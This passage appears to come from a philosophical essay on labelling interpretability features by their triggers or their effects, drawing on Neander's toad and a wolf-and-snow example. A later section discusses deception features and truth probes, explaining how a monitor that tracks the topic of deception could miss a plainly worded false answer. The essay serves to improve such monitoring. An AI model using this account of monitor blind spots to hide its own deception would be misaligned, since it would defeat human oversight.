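*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives a clearer case. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its triggers. But the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". The existing automatic label, which describes when the neuron is active, doesn't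 include that name.

They used a method called the J-lens to read what neurons contribute. In essence, it estimates which words a small change inside the model would make more likely later on, averaged over many positions in text. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a share of occasions, not of neurons, and it depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and have developed an improved version.

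A neuron with many triggers may still have a single describable effect, so whether one label is enough can depend on whether researchers want to describe the triggers or the effect. They can also use both. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as methods that require training.

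## Should features be named after what triggers them?

Interpretability researchers can label a feature by what activates it or by what it does to the network's output, and the two labels often differ. Philosophers face a similar choice about the toad's T5(2) cells, so an argument modelled on Neander's might support naming features after their triggers. Neander herself wrote about animal perception and didn't extend her argument to artificial networks.

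Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite Neander's account of the toad when they argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares ideas of representation in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, and mentions the frog as a case where the content is still disputed. Neither work applies the example to feature labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a state represents anything from what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein mainly address the first question, whereas a feature label answers the second.

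### Wolves and snow

Imagine a network that sorts photographs into wolves and dogs. Its training set contains 500 photographs of each, and most of the wolves are standing on snow.

| | On snow | Not on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 475 | 25 |
| Dogs | 25 | 475 |

One feature is active whenever there is snow in the photograph, and it makes the network more likely to answer "wolf". It is active for 500 photographs, 475 of which show wolves. A researcher who looked through those 500 might label the feature "wolf". That label would correctly predict the feature's activity for 950 of the 1,000 photographs, or 95%. "Snow" would be right for all 1,000, but a researcher satisfied with 95% might never try it.

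Now suppose the researcher tests the network on 100 wolves on grass and 100 dogs on snow. The feature is inactive for all the wolves and active for all the dogs, so the label "wolf" wrongly predicts when the feature is active in all 200 cases, and "snow" in none. If the network relied on this feature alone, it would go from 950 correct answers out of 1,000 to none out of 200, and someone who trusted the label "wolf" would not have expected the drop.

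But "wolf" describes both the feature's effect and the condition that made this effect useful in training. If the researcher turned the feature up by hand, the network would answer "wolf". Without the feature, the network would have to guess and would get about 500 of the training photographs right instead of 950. The feature improved its answers only because snow usually went with wolves.

### Which of Neander's premises carry over?

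The premise about causal sensitivity carries over most easily. Once training has fixed a network's weights, a feature's activity depends on the input. If two situations produce the same input, the feature responds the same way to both, and no amount of training can change that. For example, no feature can respond to whether a wolf is vaccinated if vaccination doesn't change the photograph.

The order of events is similar too. A worm's nutrients affect the toad only after it has snapped. During training, the correct answer affects the network only when the training procedure adjusts the weights, after the network has produced its own answer. In both cases, success depends on something that arrives too late to trigger the response.

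Unlike the worm's food value, which doesn't affect what reaches the toad's eye, the wolf is visible in the photograph, and training could have produced a feature that responds to its ears and muzzle. The sensitivity requirement therefore doesn't rule out "wolf" as a label for every feature, but it does for this one, because this feature doesn't respond to wolves on grass. A researcher can discover that only by testing the feature on unusual photographs.

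Neander's explanatory premise depends more on what the label is for. She asks which content scientists need to explain how a perceptual capacity works. If researchers want to explain how the network gets from pixels to the answer "wolf", they should label the feature "snow". The label "wolf" would hide the step at which the network uses snow as evidence of a wolf, which is the step that goes wrong. It would also make this feature hard to distinguish from a later one that combined fur, ears and muzzle and did respond to wolves. Neander objects to "food" as the content of the toad's representation for much the same reason.

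Researchers also use labels to predict what a network will do and to change it. To predict that the network will call a husky in the snow a wolf, they need to know both that snow activates the feature and that the feature favours "wolf". To make the network answer "wolf" more often, they need to know only the feature's effect. Williams and colleagues argue that the most useful way to divide a network into parts depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how the network generalises or detect deception. If the same is true of labels, Neander's premise supports trigger labels for explaining how networks process information, but not for every other purpose.

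Neander's restriction to perceptual states may also exclude many features. A snow feature in an image network is reasonably similar to a cell in a visual system. In a language model, a feature that responds to a particular word might count as perceptual in a loose sense, but one that makes a particular word more likely to come next is closer to a motor command. Her theory doesn't cover features like this, or features for abstract subjects such as democracy. Someone could still require those features to be causally sensitive to what they represent, but would need a separate argument.

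Philosophers also dispute whether training gives features functions at all. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that reducing a network's errors is enough like natural selection to do so. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

Even if training confers functions, a feature needs more than a clear trigger to have content. Sparse autoencoders applied to a language model with random weights often produce features whose labels score about as high as those for a trained model. Nothing selected these features for responding to their triggers, so on Neander's theory they would represent nothing, however accurate their labels were.

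### What each position would have a researcher write

A label that described only a feature's benefit would be almost useless. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss (the network's measured error) or raises a reward, so every useful feature would get the same label, "something that reduces error". Similarly, on the argument that Goode and Griffiths extended, every animal would represent "fitness-enhancing thing". A benefit-based label has to describe the more specific condition that must hold for the feature's activity to reduce error. For the snow feature, this condition is that the photograph shows a wolf.

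The table applies the main positions on the toad to the snow feature.

| What the label describes | Whose view of the toad it follows | Toad's T5(2) cells | Snow feature | What the researcher has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trigger | Neander | worm-like moving thing | snow | which changes to the input change the feature's activity |
| the condition for successful use | Millikan's earlier view | food | wolf | when the feature's activity reduces error |
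| the kind of thing behind the trigger in the training data | Martínez and Artiga | prey animal | winter scene in wolf country | why the trigger and the useful condition occurred together |
| the trigger and the useful condition, as two labels | Collier | worm-like; prey | snow; wolf | both |

A worm's body produces the shape and motion that trigger the toad's cells, but a wolf doesn't produce the snow it stands on. "Wolf" therefore fails Withrington's requirement that the content be among the causes of the state, and his theory also seems to give the label "snow". Martínez and Artiga look instead for whatever explains why the properties occurred together. Here, the explanation might be that photographers found wolves in the wild in winter and dogs at home. That would suggest the label "winter scene in wolf country", which is clumsy but would help a researcher predict that the feature will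 be less useful for photographs from zoos.

In a language model, the condition for successful use may be a fact about text rather than about the things the text describes. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to encode words, and concludes that they represent facts about the contexts in which words appear. So a benefit-based label for a language model's feature may name a fact about text rather than an animal, a substance or some other thing in the world.

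Writing two labels takes more work, but it seems the best choice for the snow feature. Barez and colleagues expect that if a feature corresponds to a concept, turning the feature up or down will change behaviour associated with that concept. The label "snow" doesn't meet this expectation, because turning the feature up produces the answer "wolf", and this network never gives answers about snow. The label "wolf" fits that effect, but it doesn't describe what activates the feature. "Active on snow; favours the answer 'wolf'" correctly describes both what activates the feature and what it does. Unlike Collier's pair, it doesn't commit the researcher to saying that the feature represents a wolf.

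### When a safety label follows wording or topic

Real labels can fail in the same way as "wolf". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled as being about coffee that is also active on coffins. The words "coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so the feature appears to respond to those letters rather than to the drink.

The paper reports many features whose automatic labels don't match what activates them or what happens when researchers steer a model with them. Such mismatches could matter for safety. For example, someone might switch off a feature labelled "discrimination" to make a model fairer, even though the feature does something else.

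Work on lie detection raises a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe early studies that used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell titled their 2023 paper on such a probe *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. But the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes had trouble generalising to new cases. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then compiled new sets of statements to address this, and intervened on models to check whether the activity they had found affected the output.

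A probe can succeed on its original statements by tracking something that merely goes with truth in that collection, such as topic or wording, as snow went with wolves. High accuracy on similar statements wouldn't reveal this. Calling the activity it reads "the model's belief", or treating a mismatch between that activity and the output as a lie, would be risky before testing the probe on statements that separate truth from topic and wording.

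The same goes for a feature labelled "deception". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses claims about features, asks what could disprove such a label. If researchers chose the label because the feature was active on deceptive text, it would be circular to confirm it by checking that the feature is active on deceptive text. A better test would include two unusual kinds of text:

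- an honest newspaper report of a fraud trial, full of words like "lied" and "concealed"
- a false answer in plain, friendly language that contains no such words

The report and the false answer separate the topic of deception from deception itself, just as dogs on snow and wolves on grass separate the animal from its usual background. If the feature is active on the report but not on the false answer, it tracks the topic. A monitor built on this feature would then flag the journalist's honest report and miss the false answer.

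Even a feature that responded to actual deception might not show who was deceiving whom. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a deception feature might be active because the model is describing a character's lie, has noticed a user's lie or is about to deceive someone itself. Safety researchers mainly want to detect the last of these, and the label "deception" doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

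Causal sensitivity also limits which kinds of deception a feature could detect. An honest person and a liar can type the same message, and if nothing else in the input distinguishes them, no feature can respond to the lie. But if a process inside the model leads the model itself to give an answer that conflicts with other information it has, features in later layers could respond to that process. This may not count as lying. Williams and colleagues note that lying, as philosophers usually define it, requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions, and it is controversial whether language models have either.

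### Triggers can be abstract

A trigger label can also describe what a text is about, rather than something superficial such as snow or spelling. Suppose that a feature is active on the English word "cheese", the French "fromage" and the Spanish "queso", but not on "the big cheese" when it means the boss. Its activity depends on whether the text is about the food, not on how the word is spelled. "Cheese" would then be the correct trigger label, for the same reason that "snow" was correct for the other feature.

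Baker and colleagues give a similar example, in which an internal state has the content "there is a cat" whether the cat is seen, felt or heard. They note that such a state can be more useful because many later processes can use it without handling the differences between sight, touch and sound.

Only experiments can show whether a network has features like these, and they may show that it doesn't. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the model's activity for "The Eiffel Tower" and then restored one part at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". Researchers can alter the part they find so that the model's output places the tower in Rome, and even includes advice to fly there to see it. But when the altered model is given the prompt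 "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that this method treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, so it seems to pick out something sensitive to words, not concepts.

A model that plays the board game Othello is a more encouraging example. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could then tell from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might itself have learned the rules and worked out the position from the moves, so the researchers also changed the model's activity to match a different position. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

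The input doesn't show the board, but the moves determine the position, so a feature can be sensitive to it. The position also determines the legal moves, which the model has to predict. A feature that tracks whether a square is black is therefore triggered by the same condition that must hold for the model to use it successfully, and everyone in the toad debate could accept the same label. The dispute arises only when a network relies on something that usually, but not always, occurs with what it needs to detect.

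Findings like this are relevant to whether language models merely imitate linguistic patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that interpretability research makes that view increasingly hard to maintain, provided we interpret the findings using a theory of understanding. Naming features after their triggers is compatible with their argument, because a trigger can be as abstract as the network's processing allows.

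Other triggers may have no name. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network that has learned to pick out photographs of stop signs. They suggest that it actually detects a complicated structural property of the photographs, which they call S and which humans may be unable to grasp. Most of the stop-sign photographs used in training had S and most of the others lacked it, but S may not go with stop signs in other photographs. Changes too small for people to see can make image networks misclassify a photograph, which suggests that a photograph can show a stop sign without having S, or have S without showing a stop sign.

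This is a problem for anyone who thinks every feature should have a short trigger label. "Stop sign" would be easy to understand but sometimes wrong, and the accurate label, "S", would tell people nothing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers can map and use a learned structure before they can translate it into a familiar concept. Its examples include a learned map of smells that also predicts receptor, nerve cell and behavioural responses in distantly related species. Researchers could likewise record which inputs activate a feature and which similar ones don't, without forcing the pattern into a single word.

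### Information and use

Philosophers who write about AI mostly base content on two kinds of fact, which Chalmers calls *information* (what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions) and *use* (how the state affects later processing and behaviour). Looking for the inputs that activate a feature provides evidence about information, and steering provides evidence about use.

According to Chalmers, information works well as a basis for the content of perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts, but it often leaves several possible contents, so many theories combine the two. This fits the restriction in Neander's theory. It also suggests that trigger labels are most informative for features that resemble perception, and that labels for other features need more support from the features' effects.

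The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned these ideas into tests for language models. As Chalmers describes her criteria, a state must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting. One method for studying models repeatedly removes information about a property from a model's activity. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that occurs with it. In the wolf network, for example, removing everything that helped to predict "wolf" would also remove the information about snow. The network's worse performance wouldn't show whether it had been using information about wolves or about snow.

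Correlations alone become even less reliable in large models. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's disjunction problem to machine learning. They also cite a proof that the number of accidental correlations between a model's activity and a given property grows as models get larger. A researcher who searches millions of features for one that matches "deception" should therefore expect some to match by chance. Landau and Keren conclude that a state's content depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it.

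If we also consider how a feature is used, we can exclude many of these accidental matches, since most of them will have no suitable effect on the output. But Baker and colleagues point out that use hasn't settled what the frog's detector represents, and it doesn't settle whether the snow feature represents "snow" or "wolf" either. Two researchers could agree about everything that activates the snow feature, everything it does and how it arose in training, and still disagree about what it represents.

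They would then also disagree about where the error lies when the network calls a husky a wolf. If the feature represents snow, it was correct, and the network erred later by treating snow as evidence of a wolf. If it represents a wolf, the feature itself was wrong. They could still agree on a repair. If the network also needed to recognise snow for some other task, they could keep the feature and weaken its connection to the answer "wolf".

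People outside a network can also give its features new uses. Baker and colleagues mention that someone could use recordings of a person's brain activity to identify that person, whatever the activity represents in the brain. Similarly, a park ranger could connect the snow feature to an alarm for wolves. For the ranger, an alarm set off by a dog would be false, whatever the feature represents inside the network. To predict when false alarms were likely, the ranger would need to know that the feature responds to snow.
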